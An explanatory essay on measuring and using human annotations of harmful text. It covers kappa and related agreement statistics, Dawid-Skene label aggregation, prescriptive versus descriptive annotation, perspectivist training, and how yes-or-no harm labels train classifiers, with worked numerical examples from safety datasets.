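Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two annotators' shares of items in each class and adding the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse. It applies when exactly two annotators have labelled the same items.

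Fleiss' kappa is for three or more annotators. For each item, it uses the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two out of three people say "harmful", only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. The average over all items replaces Pₒ, and Pₑ is calculated from everyone's pooled labels. Different people may label different items, but every item needs the same number of labels.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and tolerates missing labels, which makes it convenient for crowdsourced data. It compares the observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement Dₑ expected by chance:

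α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others. On a severity scale, a researcher might count "minor" against "moderate" as a small disagreement and "no harm" against "severe" as a large one. The researcher has to choose how much each disagreement counts, and a different choice gives a different alpha for the same labels. If the classes have no order and there are many items, alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa.

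### Why rare classes lower kappa

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 chatbot answers. Both flag 20 as harmful, each flags another 30 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 920. Their raw agreement is 94%. Because each flagged 5%, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

Now suppose that harmful answers are as common as safe ones. Both annotators flag the same 470 answers and pass the same 470, and each again flags 30 that the other passes. Raw agreement is still 94%, but chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.88.

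There are 60 disagreements in both batches, but they matter more when harm is rare. In the first batch, each annotator flagged 50 answers and the other confirmed only 20 of them, or 40%. In the second, the other confirmed 470 out of 500, or 94%. A formula from Artstein and Poesio makes the connection exact. When two annotators flag equally often, kappa is the share of one annotator's flagged answers that the other also flagged, minus the share of the first annotator's passed answers that the other flagged:

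- Harm rare: 20/50 − 30/950 = 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37
- Harm common: 470/500 − 30/500 = 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88

When harmful text is rare, the second term is close to zero, so kappa is roughly the probability that a second annotator will label a text harmful if the first one did.

Rare classes also make kappa less precise, because it then depends on a handful of items. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends always reporting a confidence interval. The 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.49 for the first batch and from about 0.85 to 0.91 for the second.

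### A flaw or a fair warning?

Many researchers think it absurd that two people who agree on 94% of items should get a kappa of 0.37, and some use other measures. One is the prevalence-adjusted kappa, which assumes that chance agreement between two classes is always 50%. It then reduces to 2Pₒ − 1, where Pₒ is the observed agreement, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains. This gives 0.88 for both batches. Another measure, the statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1, takes chance agreement for two classes to be 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items the annotators flag. As harm becomes rarer, this estimate of chance agreement shrinks, whereas kappa's grows.

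The best evidence against kappa comes from an experiment with known right answers. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. People who guessed were in practice choosing between the two longest bars, so they should have agreed by luck on the right bar about as often as they agreed on the wrong one. The researchers therefore doubled the number of wrong agreements to estimate the total due to luck, and subtracted this from raw agreement to get the "true" reliability. When 99% of the right answers belonged to one class, true reliability averaged 0.56 and kappa averaged 0.04. Over all 384 sessions, raw agreement was the best predictor of true reliability, AC1 was second, and kappa was among the worst. On average, raw agreement overestimated true reliability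 by 13 percentage points, and kappa underestimated it by more than 31.

The result is less damaging for harm labels than it looks. Each session had 100 items, so at 99 to 1 only one belonged to the rare class, and "true reliability" depended almost entirely on labels for the common class. People who label chatbot answers for harm usually care most about the rare class. The researchers also assembled the lopsided sessions afterwards from a shared pool of judgements, so participants probably never faced the long run of identical answers that tempts a bored annotator to stop reading.

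Suppose one of the annotators in the first batch does stop reading and passes everything. The last column of this table shows the result.

| | Harm rare | Harm common | Harm rare, one annotator passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20 | 470 | 0 |
| Only one flags | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Both pass | 920 | 470 | 950 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
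| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Every measure except Cohen's kappa is higher than in the first column, although one of the annotators is now useless. Artstein and Poesio defend low kappas by arguing that reliability means being able to tell the classes apart, and that people can agree on most items without doing so when one class is very common.

Kappa is a poor guide to annotators' skill because it also depends on how common harmful answers are. Suppose two annotators each catch 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is about 0.58 if half the answers are harmful, but 0.33 if only 5% are. Their skill is the same in both cases, but their "harmful" labels are less reliable when harmful answers are rare. When half the answers are harmful, 94% of the answers that one of them flags are harmful. When only 5% are, this drops to 46%,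 because there are many more safe answers to flag by mistake. A low kappa on a rare class is therefore a reason to distrust the labels, even when the annotators are skilled.

### Low kappas in safety benchmarks

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots as mental health counsellors. The language model GPT-4o-mini played a client and tried to draw harmful replies out of each chatbot. It then scored the severity of the harm from 1 to 5, with 2 or more counting as harmful. To check these scores, two experts independently labelled 100 dialogues as harmful or not. The model agreed with one expert on 86.8% of the dialogues, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.327.

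Here the rare class is "not harmful". The published percentages imply that the model and the expert both labelled 75 of the 91 usable dialogues harmful and 4 harmless, and that their labels differed on the other 12. The expert labelled nine dialogues harmless, and the model gave the same label to fewer than half of them. Labelling every dialogue harmful would have matched the expert 90.1% of the time, more often than the model did. Because so few dialogues were harmless, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.62.

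The model agreed with the other expert less often, on 80.0% of the 90 dialogues, but kappa was higher, at 0.387. This expert labelled more dialogues harmless (23), and the model labelled 14 of those harmful.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model's scores align well with expert judgement. That is reasonable for harmful dialogues, since the model caught over 90% of those each expert identified, but not for harmless ones. Labelling too many dialogues as harmful would inflate the benchmark's main finding, that attempts to provoke harm succeeded between 91.4% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the chatbot. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, relabelled the counsellors' replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 41% to 62% of them.

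Two questions in the same study can have almost the same raw agreement but very different kappas. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority labels of human annotators in *MME-Safety*, a benchmark of prompts that combine images and text. Agreement was 93.3% on whether an answer was relevant to the question and 93.9% on whether it contained a refusal, but the kappas were 0.630 and 0.870. The researchers attribute the lower kappa for relevance to imbalance, because most answers were relevant. The kappas imply that chance agreement was about 82% for relevance and 53% for refusal.

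In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used social media comments to track harms from AI, two annotators checked samples of an automated system's output. In some samples, one annotator gave the same answer every time, so kappa was exactly 0. The paper attributes this to a quirk of kappa and cites high raw agreement and AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. The annotator may well have been right every time, but these answers don't show that they can recognise the other class. A better check would include more items that probably belong to the rare class, as OpenAI's audits did.

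*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha because, for some of its questions, almost every label is "no". Publishing the four counts (both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, both pass) would be even more useful, since readers could then calculate any agreement measure.

There is no accepted threshold for a good kappa, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice "little more than a black art". On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, values from 0.4 to 0.6 are "moderate" and those from 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial", but Krippendorff considers 0.8 the minimum for any serious purpose.

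### Combining several labels into one

When several people have labelled an item, most teams keep the majority label. This removes many errors if annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose each annotator catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and 5% of all answers are harmful. Only 46% of the answers flagged by a single annotator are then harmful, but a majority vote of three annotators raises this to 87%.

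Majority voting gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Suppose that harmful and safe answers are equally common, and that an annotator who is right 90% of the time calls an answer harmful while two who are right 60% of the time call it safe. The majority label is "safe". To weigh the votes properly, calculate how likely these three labels would be in each case:

- If the answer is harmful: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
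- If the answer is safe: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability that the answer is harmful is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so the minority is probably right. This probability also depends on the base rate. If only 5% of answers were harmful, the same three labels would give a probability of 0.17.

Usually nobody knows how accurate each annotator is, because that would require knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for patients' medical records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their method estimates the right answers and the annotators' error rates together:

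1. Make a first guess at the probability of each class for every item, for example from the share of votes.
2. Treating these probabilities as correct, estimate how common each class is and how often each annotator mistakes one class for another.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probabilities for every item, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The method estimates a separate error rate for each class, which a single accuracy figure would not show. If an annotator misses 40% of harmful answers but wrongly flags only 2% of safe ones, their "harmful" label multiplies the odds of harm by 30 (0.6 / 0.02), while their "safe" label only reduces the odds to about two-fifths of their previous value (0.4 / 0.98).

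*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the methods in simulations with three, five or seven votes per item. The Dawid-Skene method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when none of the simulated annotators was adversarial, and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Weighting each vote by a single reliability score barely improved on majority voting.

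These simulations suit the Dawid-Skene method because the annotators' mistakes were independent, as the method assumes. Real annotators are often misled by the same text. If three of them share a misconception, the method will rate all three as more accurate because they agree, and may give less weight to a fourth who is right.

The method also needs more than two annotators, or some outside information. With two annotators and two classes, it has to estimate five unknowns, which are the base rate and two error rates for each annotator. The four counts of their joint answers provide only three independent numbers, so many different sets of error rates fit equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models, and therefore started the calculation from 400 examples that people had labelled.

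The original method ignores that some items are harder to label than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the annotator's ability and b is how easy the item is. If b is zero, the probability is one half for every annotator, which is no better than guessing.

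### Relabelling hard prompts

Labels with modest agreement can still be better than the labels they replace. Ferrao and colleagues had two or more people label 225 of their prompts. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the four-point harm scale. When they reduced the scale to safe and harmful, agreement (kappa) was 0.55.

The researchers say the disagreements were mostly between nearby points on the scale rather than between safe and harmful. But the two middle points, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", are next to each other and on opposite sides of that boundary. If the two classes were roughly balanced, a kappa of 0.55 means that in about a fifth of cases, two annotators still disagreed on whether a prompt was harmful.

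The researchers deliberately picked hard prompts, so the result doesn't show how well people would agree on ordinary ones. Raw agreement would almost certainly be higher, but kappa might not be, since harm would also be much rarer.

The new annotators changed the original WildGuardMix labels from safe to harmful for 15.2% of all prompts and from harmful to safe for 12.3%. The kappa between the old and new labels can't have been much above 0.45, so the new annotators seem to have agreed with one another more than with the original labels.

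To find out which labels were more useful, Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches with the share of the prompts it flags that are harmful. Mean F1 on held-out data rose from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the new ones.

This is a small gain for changing more than a quarter of the labels. It may be small because classifiers can tolerate many random mistakes, which have no pattern to learn. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which classifiers learned well from very noisy labels if the errors were random, but poorly from more consistent labels if the errors followed a pattern. Agreement therefore predicts poorly how useful labels will be for training. A few systematic errors, such as labelling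 every mention of a minority group as hateful, could harm training more than many random ones.

### Consistent but wrong

Labels are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure, and even perfect agreement between annotators can't establish that. Suppose a guideline tells annotators to label an answer harmful if it contains the word "kill". Careful annotators would reach a kappa of 1, but they would label instructions for killing a frozen computer program as harmful and a reply telling a user with diabetes to skip their insulin as harmless.

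Annotators can also agree because they share a prejudice or lack the same knowledge, like the three who saw no danger in combining simvastatin with grapefruit juice. James warns that people from similar backgrounds may agree closely while overlooking other points of view, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgements. For example, two hurried annotators who both flag every answer that mentions a drug will look more reliable than two careful annotators who sometimes disagree about the dose.

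Evidence that labels are valid has to come from something other than agreement between annotators. A pharmacist can check a label on medical advice, and a researcher can compare a sentiment label with the number of stars the reviewer gave. The improvement in F1 is evidence of this kind for the new prompt labels, although it depends on the test labels being right. Many judgements of harm can't be checked in a comparable way. One prompt in that study asked for a comedy sketch about refugees, and the annotator labelled it "uncertain harmful". A second annotator who found the request harmless wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

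## What should be done when annotators disagree because their values differ?

Two annotators can understand every line of a comedy sketch about refugees and still disagree about whether it is harmful. One thinks people who have fled a war should be spared such jokes, and the other thinks nobody should be exempt from them. Neither has misread the text or missed a fact, so correcting them won't resolve the disagreement. Researchers can give both annotators a rule to apply or record both opinions.

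In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive annotation, where annotators apply one written standard, from descriptive annotation, where they give their own views. They don't consider either approach superior, but they argue that researchers should choose one deliberately. Many datasets fall in between. For example, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues gave the annotators who sorted their tweets a brief definition of hate speech that left them to judge the writer's intent. The resulting labels don't consistently reflect one standard or clearly show what people believe.

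### The case for each approach

A company that moderates a website needs labels that follow its policy. If annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the team can find out which and fix it. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the values behind the labels, object to a clause and demand a change, which they can't do when the labels reflect the private opinions of anonymous crowdworkers. The BeaverTails project, which accepted a batch of labels only if the researchers agreed with at least 90% of them, is a clear example of prescriptive annotation.

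Descriptive annotation works like an opinion poll with very specific questions, so disagreement is part of the result and can show which judgements people share. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey in which people in all eight countries studied regarded support for mass murder as very harmful, but views on sexually explicit language varied widely. A team that wrote a single rule for both subjects would not discover this difference. In a descriptive project, a low kappa (agreement corrected for chance) shows that people are divided, and retraining the annotators until it rose would be a mistake.

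### The same 200 tweets under three sets of instructions

To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 annotators in the UK and randomly divided them into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

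| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal question | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The figures imply that the less common class received 17% to 21% of the labels in all three groups, so its rarity doesn't explain the differences in kappa.

The guidelines evidently made people much more consistent. A short definition didn't, and the control group, which received only that definition, tended to disagree about the same tweets as the people who gave their personal opinions. This suggests that annotators given a vague standard use their own instead. However, the guidelines may not explain all of the improvement, because in the published wording the researchers asked only the group with guidelines to set their personal feelings aside.

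The researchers used only tweets on which earlier annotators had split two to one. Annotators would probably agree more on ordinary tweets, whatever instructions they were given, so the experiment doesn't show how divided people are about hate speech in general. But the selection makes the 0.78 more impressive.

The high agreement doesn't show that the guidelines were right or that the annotators came to share the standard. If the researchers had asked for their personal views afterwards, the annotators might have been as divided as everyone else.

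### Dialect and the annotator's beliefs

Some of the best evidence that labels depend on the annotator concerns African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Its speakers consider both "I saw him yesterday" and the dialect equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) show in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 6% and the second 95%.

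Classifiers seem to learn a bias against African American English from their labels. In the dataset from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, tweets whose vocabulary suggested the dialect were more likely to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42). When Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on those labels, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white writers. These figures treat the annotators' labels as correct, so if the annotators were too quick to call the dialect offensive, the true gap is larger. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

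A correlation could also arise from the way researchers collected the tweets, for instance by searching for a list of hateful terms. Sap, Card and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and five annotators per tweet in each condition. With no extra information, annotators answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they encouraged annotators to think about the author's likely race. The tweets were the same in every condition, so the text alone can't have determined the labels. Some annotators may have understood the tweets better with the extra information, while others may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

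For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black, such as a complaint that there is no white history month. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53). The annotators' race mattered much less, with Black annotators rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators rating them 3.59. Recruiting annotators of different races would therefore be a poor substitute for asking about their beliefs.

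The results for African American English were weaker than later accounts suggest. Black and white annotators' ratings of its offensiveness didn't differ significantly, though Röttger and colleagues cite the study as evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to find the dialect toxic. Among the 641 annotators, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of the dialect was only 0.09, and those ratings were of racism rather than offensiveness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports this as a finding that people with more racist beliefs are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

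### Conversations with chatbots and posts about an election

The largest differences can be between annotators and the people who write the rules. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety labels for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The same 104 annotators, recruited in the United States from a range of ethnic and age groups, labelled every conversation. Another 19 were excluded for poor work. For each conversation, annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe.

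Safety experts at the company, who also write guidelines for such work, labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the annotators' majority label on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% of all the conversations unsafe when the majority had labelled them safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. The same chatbot would therefore look much safer if its developer used the majority's labels instead of the experts'.

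Differences between demographic groups are harder to establish. Aroyo and colleagues found that some characteristics mattered more than others, and that which ethnic group agreed most among themselves depended on how agreement was measured. Latino annotators came first on a chance-corrected measure, and white annotators on the share of people who chose the most popular label.

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 American crowdworkers labelled 1,000 posts about the 2024 presidential election for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. Political ideology had the strongest association with the "speculation" label, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). Annotators further to the right were slightly more likely to label posts as hate speech and slightly less likely to label them as speculation.

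These results are weak evidence about conservatives or Republicans in general. Only six of the 34 annotators were conservative and only three were Republicans, so one person's habits could account for much of a group's result. The significance tests treated about 3,000 judgements as independent, although they came from 34 people. The hate speech finding doesn't contradict the more lenient ratings that conservatives gave anti-Black posts in *Annotators with Attitudes*. The election study's definition of hate speech included false statements that damage someone's reputation, and many of the posts were presumably about politicians.

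### A different belief or a mistake?

If two annotators out of five call a cruel joke harmless, they may find such jokes acceptable, or they may not have read to the end. Reviewers can check these labels against the guidelines under the prescriptive approach, but the descriptive approach has no correct answer to check against, so a careless label looks the same as an unusual opinion.

To filter out careless annotators, Aroyo and colleagues removed people who answered suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Both checks are sensible, but the second could also exclude someone who sincerely believes that nothing a chatbot says can be unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that they still need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error, badly designed tasks and poor items.

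Asking annotators for their reasons is more informative. In VariErr, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid, including their own. An annotator who later rejects their own explanation has probably made a mistake, while one who defends it against the other three may have a different but reasonable interpretation. This required 7,732 extra judgements for only 500 items. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, also recommend asking annotators to explain their labels and describe relevant experiences, values and beliefs, and paying them in a way that rewards the extra thought. They recognise that the effort isn't worthwhile for every project.

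Many disagreements mix facts with values, so reasons don't always settle them. An annotator might call a joke about a religious festival harmless because they don't know that it repeats an old slander. Once they know, they may change the label or decide that the joke is still acceptable.

### How many annotators does a survey need?

Most datasets have three to five labels per item, which is too few to measure what a population thinks. If 60% of people would call an answer harmful and five randomly chosen people label it, there is a 32% chance that the majority will call it safe. To estimate the true share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 90 people to label that one answer.

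The DICES researchers exceeded this number, but only for a small set of conversations. At the median time of two minutes per conversation, the original 123 annotators would have needed more than 1,400 hours in total to label all 350. With the same number of judgements and three annotators per conversation, the team could have labelled over 14,000 conversations. The second study in *Annotators with Attitudes* covered more items with fewer annotators per item, with six annotators rating each of 571 posts.

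Even with many annotators, someone has to decide which population they should represent, and that is also a question of values. Röttger and colleagues mention a project on harassment of women journalists that asked women journalists to label messages aimed at them. Labels from a sample of the general public would instead have measured how the public judges those messages.

### Training on disagreement

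A majority vote can make a dataset inconsistent even if every annotator is consistent. For example, half the annotators might always label jokes about religion as hateful, while the other half never do. If two almost identical jokes go to different groups of three annotators, the first group might include two people who object and the second only one. The majority vote would then label the first joke "hateful" and the second "not hateful". *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) identifies this problem in hate speech data and proposes keeping the individual labels.

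*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) surveys a growing body of research on perspectivism, which covers methods that try to represent different people's points of view. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect and publish every annotator's labels. In strong perspectivism, they also use the individual labels to train or test models.

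The simplest way to train on disagreement is with soft labels. If three out of five annotators say "harmful", the classifier's target is 0.6 instead of 1. A common training loss is then

loss = −[0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)],

where p is the classifier's predicted probability of "harmful". This is lowest when p is 0.6. With the majority label, the loss would be −log p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the classifier towards a certainty that the annotators didn't have. Soft labels are cheap to use once the individual labels exist, and they helped Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia.

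However, a soft label doesn't show who objected. A joke about wheelchairs might get 0.6 because all the disabled annotators and few of the others found it harmful, or because every group was split similarly. To preserve information about who disagreed, *Dealing with Disagreements* trained a network that shares most of its parts but has a separate output for each annotator. The network matched or outperformed the alternatives on seven subjective tasks, and the spread of its outputs predicted human disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty did.

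Giving each annotator a separate output becomes unwieldy when there are hundreds of annotators, many of whom have labelled only a few items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This was more accurate than using majority labels or modelling every annotator individually, and it required less computation. The groups are based on people's labels rather than their demographics, which makes sense if beliefs matter more than race or age. But the method could also group people who agree only because they share a careless habit.

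### Juries of simulated annotators

Once a model can predict individual annotators, someone still has to decide whose predictions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make this an explicit choice. Their system works as follows:

1. The person running the system decides how many seats on a jury should go to annotators with particular characteristics. For comments about women, for example, they might reserve eight of twelve seats for women.
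2. The system draws suitable jurors at random from the people who labelled the training data.
3. A model predicts how each juror would label the new comment, and the system averages the predictions.
4. The system repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the averages as its verdict.

A model predicts how each juror would label the comment, without any real juror reading it. The verdict is only as good as those predictions, and the votes of eight women on a jury may be no more than the model's guess at how women would vote. Still, a moderator can change the jury's composition and see whether the verdict changes, which is impossible with a classifier trained on majority labels.

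Predicting individual annotators' labels is difficult. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition in which 15 teams tried to predict annotators' disagreements on four datasets. In the dataset most like a binary harm dataset, 506 people labelled whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic. Always guessing the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the best system. No other team did significantly better than guessing the most common label. The best prediction of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for giving the same answer every time.

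The results were much better when the same four people had labelled a whole dataset. On items like those in VariErr, the best system reduced the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%, though it also had the annotators' written explanations. Knowing a person's earlier labels generally helped more than knowing their demographics. The overall winner found that demographic information made almost no difference, but another team benefited somewhat from nationality and ethnicity.

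None of the 2025 datasets was about harm, and every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well a system could predict new annotators' views of a harmful answer. The previous competition included hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), which describes that competition, concluded that researchers still needed to work out how best to evaluate tasks on which people often disagree.

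### Whose standard should a language model follow?

Developers of chatbots face the same choice when they collect feedback to "align" a model with human values. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, argue that "alignment" is a phrase almost everyone can support because it doesn't specify whose values are meant. They add a second choice to the one between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Developers can ask about quality in general, or about specific properties such as harmlessness. Existing projects fill all four combinations:

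| | General quality | Specific properties |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive** | OpenAI's summarisation project asked for the best summary and explained in detail what makes a summary good | Google's LaMDA project defined safety according to the company's own principles |
| **Descriptive** | A public website asks visitors which of two chatbots' answers is better | Anthropic asked people to provoke harmful answers and left them to decide what "harmful" meant |

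Most of these projects collected comparisons or ratings, so the choice isn't limited to labels. Kirk and colleagues also find projects that mix the approaches without saying so. One paper describes judgements of summaries as subjective, and on the same page discusses averaging more labels to deal with "noise". If the judgements really are subjective, the average may not match anyone's opinion.

Soft labels can preserve some of the disagreement when a chatbot is trained. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts answers into six classes that combine three levels of helpfulness with harmless or harmful. Its reward model predicts what share of people would choose each class. The training loss penalises the model more for confusing "fairly helpful and harmless" with "unhelpful and harmful" than with "unhelpful and harmless",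 whereas the usual loss can treat both errors alike.

The system then has to turn the predicted shares into one number for training the chatbot. Li and colleagues assign 1 point to a helpful, harmless answer, 0.5 to a fairly helpful, harmless one, −1 to an unhelpful, harmless one and −3 to an unhelpful, harmful one. Suppose three quarters of people find an answer helpful and harmless, and the rest find it unhelpful and harmful. Its average score is 0. An answer that everyone considers harmless, but that two thirds find fairly helpful and a third find unhelpful, also scores 0. The average therefore doesn't show that a quarter of people would find the first answer harmful, even though the model predicted it. The study used a commercial language model playing different characters in place of real people, so it doesn't show that the method captures public opinion.

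### When somebody has to decide

The strongest argument for a single standard is that a website must either remove a comment or leave it up, even if only 60% of annotators call it harmful, and people in the same position should be treated alike. If two users post the same joke and only one is banned, knowing that the moderators sincerely disagreed is little comfort to the banned user. A written rule at least gives that user a basis for an appeal.

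A rule can also protect minorities from the majority. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, people with more racist beliefs saw less racism in anti-Black posts. A descriptive survey would include their views, so anti-Black abuse would get a low soft label in a population where such beliefs were common. A company that wants to prohibit this abuse has good reason to write a rule against it rather than rely on annotators' own opinions.

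Perspectivists can reply that the people who write the rule have values too, and that a small team of experts may know little about the people whose speech it restricts. Röttger and colleagues themselves warn that choosing one belief can exclude marginalised people, and that guidelines always leave gaps for annotators to fill with their own judgement. They recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work.

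A website that keeps each annotator's label can still decide which comments to remove. It could remove those that at least 60% of annotators consider harmful, or lower the threshold to 30% for comments aimed at children. It could also give more weight to labels from annotators who belong to the group a comment targets. If its policy changes, the website can apply the new rule to the same labels, whereas it would have to relabel the comments if it had kept only the majority labels.

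This reply is convincing as an argument for collecting and publishing individual labels, but a threshold or a jury is also a standard, and someone has to choose it and defend it to the people whose judgments it overrides. For questions such as whether an answer recommends a dangerous dose, a written rule and a qualified annotator are clearly better than a survey. For jokes, insults and politics, it makes sense to survey the people affected before writing the rule, and then have annotators apply it. The survey labels would also show which parts of the rule many people are likely to reject.

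## How does a yes-or-no label train a model?

Annotators can apply a written rule to thousands of texts, but a busy website or chatbot produces far more than they could read. So developers train a classifier to reproduce the annotators' labels and use it to label the rest. They can also use labels to change what a chatbot writes.

### From labels to scores

A classifier for harm turns each text into a number s, which can be any size, and then converts s into a probability:

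p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Every method below uses the logistic function σ. It gives 0.5 when s is 0, 0.73 when s is 1 and 0.27 when s is −1.

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the label is "harmful" and 0 if it is "safe". Suppose the label is "harmful". If the classifier gives the text a probability of 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The slope of the loss with respect to s is p − y, so training pushes the score up nine times as hard in the second case as in the first.

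When harmful examples are rare, the safe ones dominate the average loss. If 1% of the examples are harmful, a classifier that gives every text a 0.01 probability of being harmful has an average loss of only 0.056, even though it scores harmful and safe texts the same. Class weighting multiplies the loss on harmful examples by w. With w = 99, the two classes have equal total weight.

Weighting also changes the meaning of the score. If annotators would label a certain kind of text harmful with probability q, the weighted loss is lowest when

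p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w = 99, a text with a 1% chance of being harmful gets a score of 0.5. Anyone who reads that score as a 50% chance of harm will overestimate the risk fiftyfold.

### From scores to verdicts

The model flags a text when its score is above a chosen threshold. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When missing a harmful text is 19 times as bad as flagging a safe one, the best threshold is 0.05, where the expected harm from either mistake is equal (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). In the ideal case, weighting harmful examples by 99 during training and flagging above 0.5 gives the same results as using no weights and flagging above 0.01. Changing the threshold is easier because it requires no retraining.

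Most flags can be wrong even if the classifier is good. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. This is what happens with 10,000 outputs:

| | 1% of outputs harmful | 50% of outputs harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 90 of 100 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Safe outputs flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 95% |
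| F1 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

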